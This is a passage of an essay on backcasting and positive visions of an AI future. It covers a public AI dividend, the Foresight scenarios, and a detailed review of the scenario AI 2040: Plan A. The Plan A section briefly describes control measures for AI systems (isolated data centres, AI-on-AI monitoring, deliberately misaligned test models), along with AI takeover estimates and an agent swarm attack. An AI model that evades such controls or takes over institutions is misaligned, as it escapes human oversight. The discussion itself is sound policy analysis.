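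The same test separates two measures in Anthropic's economic framework. Tax credits for firms that keep their staff prolong an economy in which people live on wages, while investment accounts for all Americans begin to provide another source of income. Sharpe and colleagues point out that prolonging the old system is not necessarily wrong, and families have to pay rent in 2030 whatever the economy looks like in 2045. But a government that spends all its money on protecting wages may have nothing to replace them with when the middle years end.

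Participants also discuss who has the power to block a change. Large companies, for example, can buy up an innovation that threatens them or gain influence over their own regulators. Many positive visions of AI leave out anyone with this power, so this discussion alone would improve them. It is unclear whether the workshops lead to anything. Sharpe and colleagues have used the method in about 180 situations and trained 135 people in it, but they state that they are not testing its effectiveness.

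### What became of three Dutch projects

Quist did look for effects. From the early 1990s, companies, officials, researchers and campaigners in the Netherlands joined projects to imagine a sustainable future and plan the first steps towards it. He chose three projects on food and farming, two from a Dutch government programme and one from an EU-funded international project. He interviewed about 30 people and traced what had happened in the five to ten years after each one ended. He didn't ask whether the imagined futures had arrived, since they would take another 30 years or more to do so.

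| Project | Budget | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing much of the meat people eat with other protein foods | About €2 million | A research programme with €1.5 million of outside funding; €5–10 million of business spending on products and supply chains |
| Combining farming with nature, recreation and water management on the same land | About €2 million | A €5–10 million programme in the Winterswijk region; similar planning in other regions |
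| Sustainable food in households | About €200,000 | A few funding proposals, all rejected |

The first two projects led to a good deal of activity, including a new product from the dairy company Campina. All of it was small compared with Dutch food and farming as a whole, and Quist thought most of it would not have happened without government money. After the household project failed to get funding, its networks broke up and people stopped using its visions of the future.

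The successful projects had ten times the household project's budget, along with other advantages. Senior people in ministries and companies protected them, each had two energetic champions, and participants contributed money or a lot of working time. Each group also developed a single vision, whereas the household project kept three. Because the successful projects shared all these advantages, three cases aren't enough to tell which ones mattered. We also can't tell what would have happened without the projects, since vegetarian food was already gaining market share. Quist had worked on the meat project in 1994 and later ran the household one, so he wasn't a complete outsider.

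His study is still better evidence than most writers of positive visions can offer. It suggests that a shared picture of the future can help people coordinate for years after the meetings end, if somebody pays for the next step. In the study, the meat industry hardly fought the idea of replacing its products, because it didn't see this as a serious threat. The agriculture ministry later stopped supporting the work, partly because meat was important to the economy.

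### A dividend in 2045, worked backwards

Backcasting is named for working backwards from a chosen future, but Quist noticed that its users have developed this difficult step less than any other part of the method.

Suppose in 2045 every adult American holds an equal share in a public fund that owns a 20% stake in the companies earning the most from AI. Nobody can sell their share. The fund builds its stake from new shares that each company has to issue to it every year.

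If the first shares arrive in 2034, there will be twelve issues by 2045. Each has to equal about 1.9% of the company's existing shares, since twelve increases of 1.9% multiply the number of shares by about 1.25, leaving the other owners with 1/1.25, or 80%. By 2038, after five issues, the fund must own about 9%. If Congress delays the first shares until 2040, the size of each issue has to double to 3.8%.

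The size of the payment depends on the companies' profits. If they pay shareholders $3 trillion in 2045, the fund receives $600 billion, or about $2,000 for each of roughly 290 million adults. Even if the fund owned the companies outright, each adult would get only about $10,000. A writer can therefore describe a 2045 in which everybody receives a share of AI income but most people still need a job.

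| Year | What has to be in place | Who has to act, and why |
|---|---|---|
| 2045 | The fund owns 20% and pays every adult | Congress leaves the money alone, because nearly every voter receives some of it |
| 2038 | The fund owns 9% and has survived a change of government | The new governing party keeps its opponents' law, because repealing it would stop people's payments |
| 2032 | Congress has made the share issues compulsory, and companies can't avoid them by moving abroad | Nobody obvious |
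| 2027 | A small fund holds some AI shares on behalf of all adults | An AI company gives the shares to win goodwill in Washington, and the administration wants credit for the payments |

The motive in 2038 has a precedent in Alaska. Jay Hammond, the governor who introduced the state's dividend, wanted residents to have a personal reason to defend the fund against politicians who would otherwise spend it. This has partly worked. Alaska still pays the dividend, but since 2016 its politicians have usually set it below the amount calculated by the old formula.

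The 2027 step is also believable, because OpenAI has already discussed giving the government a 5% stake. The treasury secretary's idea of putting such shares into children's accounts would not be enough, because anyone over 35 in 2045 would have been too old for a children's account in 2027.

The plan fails between 2027 and 2032, when a gift from one company has to become an obligation for all of them. Even if profits were already as high as in 2045, the fund's first dividend would be less than $200 per adult. Somebody who has lost a job needs much more than that, and needs it sooner. A member of Congress who voted for the law would make enemies of some very rich companies and have little to show voters.

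In 1976 Sweden's trade union confederation backed a similar plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner, under which profitable firms would issue new shares every year to funds that represented employees. Business owners organised against it, and tens of thousands of people marched through Stockholm in protest in October 1983. Parliament passed a much weaker version that December, and a new government abolished the funds after the 1991 election. The funds never paid citizens a dividend, so few people had a personal reason to save them.

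A planner who finds this gap can look for a moment when companies would want to agree. In 2008 and 2009 the American government took shares in banks and in General Motors in return for rescuing them. AI companies might accept similar terms if the boom in data centres ends badly. The government could also borrow to pay a larger dividend from the start, though $1,000 for every adult would cost $290 billion a year. Preparing for these options in 2027 would mean drafting the terms of a rescue or finding out how much the fund could safely borrow. But planners can't count on a financial crisis in 2032, and AI companies that stay profitable will have no reason to accept a rescue.

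The futurist Andy Hines describes a useful check. His team worked backwards from scenarios for 2090 to 2060 and then to 2035. They then forecast forwards from 2035 to 2060 and compared the results. A forward forecast for the dividend, starting in 2027, will probably show that by 2032 there is a small fund with a stake in one company, but no law.

### Two futures for 2035

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes work on emerging technologies, published two scenarios in August 2025 that address the same kind of gap, both extending to 2035. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviewing experts and revised them over several rounds of comments. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes them as starting points for criticism, not predictions or endorsements.

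Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) presents two alternatives to the default race towards AGI. In the Tool AI scenario, people use powerful systems with little ability to act on their own to get many of the benefits they expect from AGI. In the d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration) scenario, progress comes from many independent groups that favour defensive technologies. Each scenario includes a timeline, what would make it possible and what people would have to give up. The source also considers how people might combine the two.

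Foresight also turned key milestones into questions on the forecasting site Metaculus and offered $5,000 for the best comments. This improves on the worldbuilding contest because outsiders can estimate how likely a particular step is, and later check whether it happened, without having to accept or reject the whole story.

The Tool AI path depends on companies giving up AI systems that can finish a job alone. Customers will pay for such systems, and a developer that uses them in its own research can overtake one that doesn't. Since the scenario appeared, the leading companies have moved quickly toward these systems, and their agents now do a substantial part of AI research.

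Somebody therefore has to make autonomy less profitable. Foresight asked Anthony Aguirre, who contributed to the scenario, to test it in a podcast that covered incentives and legal liability. Liability could give companies a reason to limit autonomy. If a company had to pay for any harm its agents did, even when it hadn't been careless, its insurer might insist that a person approve each risky action. But Congress or the courts would first have to impose that liability, against the wishes of the companies that sell agents.

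The d/acc path is easier to start, since no single company has to hold back. Some of the people Foresight consulted already work on parts of it, including vaccines, privacy software and new ways of funding public goods. In Three Horizons terms, these projects are small examples of the future in the present. The path gets harder later, when independent groups with modest budgets would have to keep up with companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, or persuade those companies to share what they build.

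Foresight named 26 people who gave interviews or comments. They work mainly at research organisations, nonprofits and technology companies, and none is listed as representing a trade union or a legislature. Unlike participants in the successful Dutch projects, they were not committing money or staff to a next step. Quist's evidence suggests there would be little direct follow-up. But Foresight's stated aim was to widen the range of futures that people consider, and Lovins's article shows that a well-timed alternative can do that.

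### Who chooses the goal

In its launch post, Foresight asks what futures are possible "if we steer AI in different directions". Backcasting seems to need such a "we", a group that picks a future and then carries out the steps, but OpenAI, the Chinese government and a laid-off accountant in Ohio do not form one. Robinson's six steps do not specify who sets the goals. Hodgson and Midgley raise a similar problem in *Bringing Foresight into Systems Thinking* for any attempt to improve a system, because people first have to agree on which system they are improving and in whose interests.

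The Dutch projects partly confirm the objection. They involved a wide range of people, but the organisers controlled the process in all three, and in the two successful ones only small groups had much influence over the vision. Agreement among the participants did not stop the agriculture ministry, which had the interests of meat producers in mind, from later withdrawing its support. Quist's comparison also suggests a trade-off between keeping several visions open and getting results, since the project that kept three open achieved the least.

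Sharpe and colleagues reply that participants don't have to agree on the future. A workshop can show them where they disagree and whose cooperation they would need. They add that change often comes from challengers outside the existing system, so a plan doesn't need everyone's consent. This makes backcasting more realistic, but also makes it a tool for a coalition that expects opponents.

People who want different futures can each work backwards from their own and compare early steps. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet advises officials to identify a range of possible futures before they choose one, partly so that the preferred future isn't simply a continuation of the present. Suppose one group wants the AI dividend, a second wants guaranteed public jobs, and a third wants to slow AI down until wages can adjust. By 2027 all three need reliable figures on which jobs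 are disappearing and which companies are gaining. The first two also need a tax system that can collect more from capital. They could cooperate on these steps for several years before they had to choose between their goals.

The companies' shareholders may not want any of these futures, and they can use the method too. A lobbyist who works backwards from a 2045 with no public stake in AI will notice that the plan for a dividend is weakest in 2032, and that the easiest way to stop it is to keep the law in committee.

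## AI 2040: Plan A, a recommended path year by year

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 90-page scenario published by Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project on 9 July 2026, covers the years from 2027 to 2040. It begins in a world much like that of *AI 2027*, but the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In the scenario, the United States starts paying an AI dividend in 2032, the same year in which the plan worked backwards from 2045 gets stuck.

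The team recommends the plan but does not predict that governments will adopt it. Hamamoto (2026) points out in *What Is AI 2040?* that if governments did adopt it, the team would expect something like the results it describes. Project lead Thomas Larsen and his five co-authors have revised the scenario several times since July, so early reviews often give different figures from the current version.

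### Testing a policy by writing its story

The team calls its method "scenario scrutiny" and argued for it in an earlier post, "Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy". They think that when somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which an AI policy proposal succeeds, most proposals turn out to be messier, or less likely to work, than their supporters had admitted.

Suppose a senator proposes that the United States and China agree not to train AI systems above a certain size. To write the story of how that would happen, she has to decide who checks compliance. American companies will complain that Chinese inspectors in their data centres are there to steal their designs, but without inspectors each government will suspect the other of cheating. So she needs something her proposal didn't mention: a device that measures a training run without revealing the design, which engineers have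 to build before the talks begin.

The test is better at exposing bad policies than at proving that a policy is good, because the writer also decides how everyone in the story behaves. If a step looks impossible, the writer can make it work by assuming an unusually wise president.

### From an election to an inspection regime

In the scenario, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that changes little. By 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice as much as the American military budget. In 2029 the president declares that the race to superintelligence must end and proposes international cooperation, which China accepts.

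China's leaders have several reasons to accept. They worry about unemployment, unrest and AI systems that nobody controls, and they fear what the United States might do to them if it got superintelligence first. Astral Codex Ten adds that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

Because neither country trusts the other, they begin with crude checks. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers publicly declare their major purchases and sales, starting with companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Analysts compare the lists, since every chip a factory sold should appear on some buyer's list. Each country also sends inspectors to the other's sites. About 1% of the computing power sold can't be traced this way, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners had scrapped the chips. Analysts use satellite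 images to find data centres containing half of it. Governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who reveals the rest.

All new training stops in the meantime. People can keep using existing models while technicians fit data centres with devices that would reveal any training. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and they depend on machines from a single Dutch company, so a determined government could probably keep track of new chips. By the end of the year, most countries have joined the agreement and formed a body called the Consortium.

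Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. Members slow down whenever they need more time to be confident of safety. They publish almost all AI research but keep customers' use of the models private. They spread AI widely, so that dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. They improve AI mainly by using more chips instead of better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't erase knowledge of an algorithm.

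Publishing research is also the main way the plan prevents a few people from gaining too much power. If rivals and outside auditors can see how a company trained its model, its chief executive will find it hard to make the model secretly loyal to himself. The countries also divide computing power and robots, with 35% going to the United States, 20% to China and 45% to everyone else.

AI 2040: Plan A considers what happens if the agreement breaks down. A long slowdown leaves the world with a huge stock of chips, which could drive a very fast race once the limits were gone. The two governments therefore build their new data centres where the other could easily attack them, China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, American and Canadian forces would try to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy the centres before they were captured. The same would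 happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

This is a failure branch, which few positive visions have. But the threat may become less believable as the economy comes to depend on AI. By 2035 AI and robots do about 85% of all work by value, so a government that destroyed its data centres would also destroy most of its citizens' income. An opponent might bet that the government would rather negotiate.

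### A dividend before most of the jobs disappear

In 2032 the American economy grows by about 50%. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarizes Kokotajlo's July interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. It describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, and where only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. In the version Hamamoto read in October, the employment rate falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. World output grows about 200-fold over the decade, or 70% a year.

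Growth this fast could start a new arms race. According to Astral Codex Ten, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio between them would increase ninefold in ten years. Members therefore allow AI-driven growth only in special economic zones that all of them can monitor.

The government charges companies for permits to run chips and robots and pays most of the money to American adults. Each adult receives $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. The 2032 payments would cost about $12 trillion, compared with the roughly $7 trillion the federal government now spends each year. If the economy grew at its usual 3% until 2032, that year's payments would equal about a third of national output.

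The dividend therefore depends on the growth forecast, the part of the plan that critics have attacked most. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, doubts that any realistic scenario includes 50% growth in one year. He thinks even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. AI 2040 presents its exact figures as uncertain but confidently predicts that AI will transform the economy enough for governments to build enormous public funds.

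The order of events is sensible, since the payments begin while about half of Americans still have jobs. It is less clear why Congress would pass the law. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that trustworthy forecasting AIs convince voters and politicians that the alternative is mass poverty. An accurate forecast would help, but a robot manufacturer could still fund the opponent of a senator who supports the law. The size of the payment may be a better explanation. Few voters would campaign for the $200 a year that a 20% stake in the AI companies might pay them at first, but $45,000 would replace many people's wages.

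The dividend for people outside the United States averages $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, less than a hundredth of what an American gets that year. Plan A calls this a concession to political reality and doesn't claim it is fair. A garment worker in Bangladesh on the minimum wage earns roughly $1,200 a year, so the average payment in 2032 would replace her wages if robots took her job but give her almost no share of the growth. Her government could do little about it, because the computing power set aside for other countries goes mainly to nuclear powers and to countries with data centres or chip factories.

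### A five-year pause and a handover

In 2035 AI systems match the top human experts in every field, and the Consortium stops making them more capable. It puts enormous numbers of them to work on alignment, without assuming that they are trustworthy. The AI systems run in data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search everyone for storage drives on the way out. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor the ones working on alignment and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers also build deliberately misaligned models in isolation to find out what they would do.

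By 2039, people are beginning to trust the AI systems. In 2040, regulators loosen the limits, and AI systems take charge of so many institutions and machines that humans could no longer shut them all down. Development then continues cautiously to superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten, human leaders still decide ordinary policy, but AI systems control the nuclear weapons and would refuse an order to use them in a coup. It also says that 2040 is partly a convenient date for the story, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems need that long to be sure.

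The Consortium can respond to a mistake by pausing, switching off data centres or, at worst, destroying them, but only until the handover. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040*, one author agreed that it may be very hard to make AI systems wise enough for the philosophical questions that follow, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully. Amodei also leaves the final settlement to AI, but Plan A at least gives people a decade to find out whether that is safe.

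*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, describes the scenario as halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty. The reviewer expects that the scenario, like most science fiction, makes the future seem easier for humans to understand than it will be.

### Five other ways to respond

"AI 2040: Plan A" also describes other plans the United States might follow in 2029. Eli Lifland estimated how well most of these plans would work if the government tried them, and five authors estimated how likely each one is. The second column of the table shows how long it would take to go from AI that fully automates programming to AI that could take over the world.

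| Plan | Time to dangerous AI | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's projects and use the larger lead for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow American companies by law | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
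| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: stop developing more capable AI indefinitely | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | Not estimated separately |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. Kokotajlo sounded slightly more hopeful in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise. He gave Plan A a 5–20% chance and put the remaining risk of catastrophe at about 15%.

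Multiplying the last two columns gives a 1% to 6% chance of reaching a great future through Plan A and a 2.5% to 5% chance through Plan D. A great future is about as likely to come from Plan D, which the authors call "atrocious", as from Plan A, which they recommend, because governments are much more likely to race. Still, it might be worth arguing for Plan A, since moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of a great future by about three points.

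Plan S is the closest rival to Plan A. AI 2040 says it might be better, and acknowledges that a simple ban is harder for inexpert regulators to get wrong. It still recommends Plan A, on the grounds that a ban would plausibly collapse within about a decade. The race would then restart with less safety research done, because researchers would not have had more capable models to study.

That argument is awkward for Plan A, whose own agreement has to last from 2029 to 2040. Plan A needs some reason why its agreement would last longer than a ban. Perhaps new medicines and rising incomes would encourage governments to stay, whereas a ban offers them only safety. Still, a government that expected to win a new race would be tempted to leave either agreement.

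### Why the president would agree

According to Astral Codex Ten, America makes only good decisions in the scenario, while every other country behaves as it normally would. The team therefore worked hard on China's reasons for signing but assumed a president wise enough to propose the deal. That assumption is convenient, because a tie appeals to the country that is behind, and the United States is ahead. Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI companies, argued in its paper *2028* (May 2026) that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments. A president who proposed a tie would have to answer that argument.

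The leading companies would have other reasons to object. They would have to publish the methods that keep them ahead, and dozens of competitors would catch up. The leading companies could afford a lot of lobbying against such a requirement.

In the scenario, frightening advances in AI convince the government that it has lost control. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought a frightened president would respond differently, because politicians see AI and China as separate problems and AI companies are unpopular enough for the government to take them over. Plan B comes close to this, since the president gains control of a single national project. But a president could nationalise the companies without quarrelling with China, and would then control the strongest AI in the world, which Plan A is meant to prevent.

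Zvi Mowshowitz lists the common objections in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. To people who say the plan will never happen, he replies "Not with that attitude" and tells them to find an alternative. His reply doesn't show that the plan is likely, but its authors don't think it is either.

Even if a president signed the agreement, it might not survive. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted only about two years. AI 2040 therefore recommends moving as fast as safety allows, so that the agreement is no longer needed after a decade or so. If alignment took twenty years, development would have to slow down, and the plan would depend on the agreement lasting that long.

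### Hidden chips and better algorithms

"AI 2040: Plan A" assumes that governments will cheat. Astral Codex Ten puts the share of computing power that might escape inspectors at 1.5% and reports the AI 2040 team's estimate that a secret project using it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A project with so little hardware could run few experiments, and the plan's limits on new algorithms would leave it fewer to copy.

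A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* post objected that somebody might discover and publish a method that makes AI superhuman even on modest hardware, which would make limits on data centres useless. The commenter wanted to restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, and to station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant pointed out that the two governments would then be the first to learn of a breakthrough and the best able to use it in secret. One of the authors was open to stricter limits if politicians would support them, but worried that these limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

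In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone argued in the plan's defense that sudden improvements that greatly reduce the computing power needed have been rare, but said they would worry more if much more effort were going into finding them. That may already be happening. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) reports a test in which Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. It made the code three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. Speeding up code is much easier than inventing a new way to learn, but the results suggest that past discoveries by humans may be a poor guide to what AI will find. By 2035 the Consortium would have to keep a vast number of expert AI systems from looking for such improvements.

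Other critics think the plan is too slow. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten argued that it would delay useful inventions for no reason if AI turned out to be less dangerous than the authors fear, and another wanted more thought about what happens if AI stops improving itself. The blog replies that a slow path could still bring cures for cancer by 2035. It admits that the whole argument is wrong if AI is on course for only a few clever inventions in the 2040s. The limits might then rarely hold anyone back, but companies would still have given up their secrets and governments would have paid for years of inspections.

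### Starting at home

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Futures Project responded on 5 August with *How to pace the US frontier*, which changes the scenario's order of events. In the scenario, the agreement with China comes before serious American regulation, but the team now thinks it may be better to regulate at home first and expand the rules into an agreement later.

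"AI 2040: Plan A" offers four tentative options. The simplest is for the government to temporarily ban companies from improving their most capable models. Another is to make companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so any company that disguised other research as safety work would be giving its results to rivals.

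Instead of following those quotas, companies could get help with AI research only from models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would hardly affect them if AI was improving slowly, but it would hold them back a lot if AI had begun to improve itself quickly. People who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly might therefore accept it.

Under the last option, independent assessors would estimate the danger each company creates, and the government would set a limit. The team's example limit is a 1% chance per company per month of an irreversible AI takeover. With three companies at that limit, the chance of a takeover within a year and a half would be 42%. The team admits that this risk is enormous, but its example assumes a 75% risk if the companies go at full speed.

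The team expects that slowing down in the United States alone would gain a year at most, because China would take about that long to catch up if American companies stopped. China learns partly by copying American models, so it would also slow down. If China got too close, the United States could speed up again. A domestic slowdown avoids the hardest step in Plan A, since an American president can regulate American companies without Chinese consent. But it would gain far less time than an agreement, and the companies would still oppose it.

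On 30 September Kokotajlo took the argument to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. Kokotajlo (2026) warned in his opening statement, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, that companies that automate AI research will have swarms hundreds of times larger than the one of roughly a thousand agents that attacked Hugging Face. He said humans would then be like a board of directors, relying on AI systems to explain what was happening. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo asked for much more transparency and for companies to cut the share of computing power they spend on AI research from about half to around 10%.

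Washington has already shown it can act quickly at home. In June the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. In September Semafor reported growing agreement on a bipartisan AI bill in the Senate. Bernie Sanders went further and helped introduce a bill close to Plan S. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

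The government has moved more cautiously towards China. In August, the think tank IFP recommended that the government use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, while tightening chip controls to extend the American lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States would propose to China a warning system for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). The hotline the two countries have already agreed on would only let one government tell the other that an AI system had escaped. Under Plan A, their inspectors would be counting chips in each other's data centres by the end of 2029.

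## Why the middle years are left out, and what the omission does to readers

Kokotajlo's team of six needed 90 pages to get from 2027 to 2040 in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Most people who write about a good future with AI skip those years, and they can give respectable reasons. But several of these are equally good reasons not to describe the end state, which the same writers describe in detail.

### The wall comes after the middle years

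One reason writers leave out the middle years is that nobody can predict what will happen. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a NASA symposium. He predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Once that happened, he argued, our models of the world would stop working, because the new era would differ from our past as much as humans differ from animals. Science fiction writers had noticed the problem first, since they try to write specific stories about what technology may do, and they increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". When Vinge asked himself what would happen a month or two after the breakthrough, he could offer only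 analogies.

But Vinge's wall stands at the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Many of the middle years come before that, and he made several predictions about them. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, he wrote, until only a small elite did productive work and true technological unemployment arrived. Radical ideas would become commonplace within months instead of decades. He thought the breakthrough might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would believe they were only adjusting a few parameters.

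If we can't predict how minds far beyond ours will behave, that mainly limits what we can say about the end state. A writer would have little basis for describing the schools and laws of 2050, but might have something useful to say about 2028. Yet positive visions tend to describe the distant future and skip the years before it. Kokotajlo was more consistent when he ended his 2021 forecast at 2026.

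A better argument for skipping the route is that if strong pressures push every society towards the same order, a writer could describe that order without explaining how people get there. In the same way, anyone can see where a marble will settle in a bowl without knowing how it will roll. Bellamy believed something like this about monopolies. But he needed to examine some of the possible routes to show that they led to the same order.

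### Multiplying the steps

A careful writer may also hesitate to publish a path because it will almost certainly turn out wrong. A path of ten steps, each with an 80% chance of working, succeeds only about 11% of the time. The worldbuilding contest asked for a 24-year timeline. If each year has a 90% chance of going as written, the whole timeline has about an 8% chance.

Leaving out the steps doesn't improve these odds. A country that pays everyone an AI dividend in 2050 can exist only if some sequence of events leads to it. So the probability of the end state is the sum of the probabilities of all the separate paths that end there:

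P(end state) = P(path 1) + P(path 2) + P(path 3) + …

If the most likely path has a probability of 11%, and the writer can think of three others at 5% each, the total is 26%. A writer who considers the dividend 60% likely must believe that other paths add 34 percentage points, and a reader can reasonably ask what those paths are.

An end state is always at least as likely as any single path to it, because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those paths. A writer can therefore be more confident about the destination than about the route. But that confidence still needs a basis, and a writer who has never tried to work out a path doesn't know whether there are several plausible ones or none.

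The multiplication is also easy to abuse. If a critic splits each of the 24 years in half and gives every half-year a 90% chance, the total drops from 8% to 0.6%, even though the timeline hasn't changed. A consistent critic would give each half-year about 95%. Many events in a timeline also don't affect its ending. In David Wood's contest entry, an AI-made song tops the charts in 2026, but world peace doesn't depend on it.

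People can also recover from failures. Suppose that when one of the ten steps fails, somebody finds another way to achieve the same thing half the time. Each step then works 90% of the time, and the whole path succeeds about 35% of the time instead of 11%. A writer can justify the higher figure only by working out what people would do after a failure, so low odds are a good reason to write about failures rather than write nothing.

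### When detail persuades too well

Readers rarely do this multiplication, and added detail can make a story seem more likely when it should seem less so. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave 142 students a short description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In a version for graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% still made the mistake.

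Added detail is particularly persuasive when it looks like a cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man chosen at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more likely that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the researchers made the man over 55 a different person, which removed the connection between age and illness, only 29% of a new group made the same error.

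They found the same effect in forecasts. In April 1982 they asked half of 245 students how likely it was that a flood in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. The other half estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that deadly. The average answers were 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for a flood caused by an earthquake. The 115 professionals who answered the question about Poland gave averages of 0.14% for the diplomatic break alone and 0.47% for the break with an invasion.

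In these forecasting experiments, each person saw only one version of the question. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a danger that the others had overlooked, in which case the others' estimates may have been too low. A detailed path can therefore reveal a possibility people had missed, as well as mislead them. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can both stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object to using scenarios as the main way to judge probability, partly because people overestimate the chance that a plan made up of likely steps will succeed. Such a plan can fail in many ways, each unlikely on its own, and a story about its success leaves them out.

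This is a fair reason to be careful about publishing a path, but a vivid end state has the same problem. Every feature Bellamy gave to Boston in the year 2000, from the industrial army to retirement at 45, makes the city easier to picture but less likely to exist. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay that applies these experiments to predictions about technology, asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds, and that question applies to utopias as well as timelines.

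People also make this error much less often when they think in numbers of cases. A reader of Plan A could imagine 100 histories that begin in 2027 and estimate in how many of them the American president proposes a deal to China. If the answer is 20, and China accepts in half of those, only ten histories remain, and data centre inspections have not yet begun in any of them.

### Losers, culprits and authors with something to lose

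Other reasons for leaving out the path have little to do with knowledge. Suppose 60% of voters want an AI dividend, but 30% of all voters would fund it only with a tax on AI companies, 20% only with a sales tax and 10% only by borrowing. A candidate who promises the dividend without saying how to fund it has majority support, but would keep at most 30% of voters after naming a method.

Opponents also learn from the explanation what they would lose. Few Swedish business owners would have organised against Rudolf Meidner's share plan if it had been only a vague hope that workers might one day share in the wealth.

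An author who helps build AI takes an even greater risk by describing the middle years. Kokotajlo's team could invent a company called OpenBrain for its scenario, but if Sam Altman wrote about an AI system escaping from an invented company in 2028, readers would assume he meant OpenAI. If he described a year in which OpenAI's customers dismissed a tenth of their staff, unions and senators would quote him. He can describe the prosperity of the 2030s without that risk.

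The evidence fits this explanation up to a point. The most detailed path comes from a nonprofit that sells no AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies for the transition, but OpenAI left out the tax rates and Anthropic left open what to do if unemployment passes its historical peaks. These are the parts most likely to make enemies, but they are also the hardest to work out, so a reader can't tell from the gap alone whether the company is being cautious or doesn't know. Plenty of people with no company to protect have also skipped the path, including Bellamy in a novel and Marx, who refused on principle to plan beyond the revolution.

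A politician who stays vague about how to reach the dividend can hold a coalition together for a while. But the dividend's supporters will still disagree about how to pay for it, and they will find this out when the legislature has to fund the first payment, perhaps with unemployment already rising.

### Bostrom's solved world

Philosophers have a better excuse for leaving out the middle years. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks readers to suppose that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it creates. Human labour is then obsolete, and people can change human nature as they like. He calls this condition "post-instrumentality", because nobody's efforts are needed for any practical purpose. He then asks what would give life meaning in this "solved world", and what people would do all day.

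Bostrom can reasonably assume the transition away here, because doing so separates two claims that people often confuse. Someone who says that life without work would be empty may mean that unemployed people are poor and have low status, or that work has a value no income could replace. Nobody is poor in Bostrom's world, so only the second claim remains. He had already written a book about how AI might go wrong, so he wasn't ignoring the danger when he asked, in Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom takes a playful dive into utopia*, "if we assume things go well, what do we want?"

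People can also judge a goal before they know how to reach it. They could see that a world without smallpox would be better before anyone had a vaccine, and this gave doctors a reason to look for one. If people had to know how to reach a goal before judging it, they couldn't decide which methods to look for.

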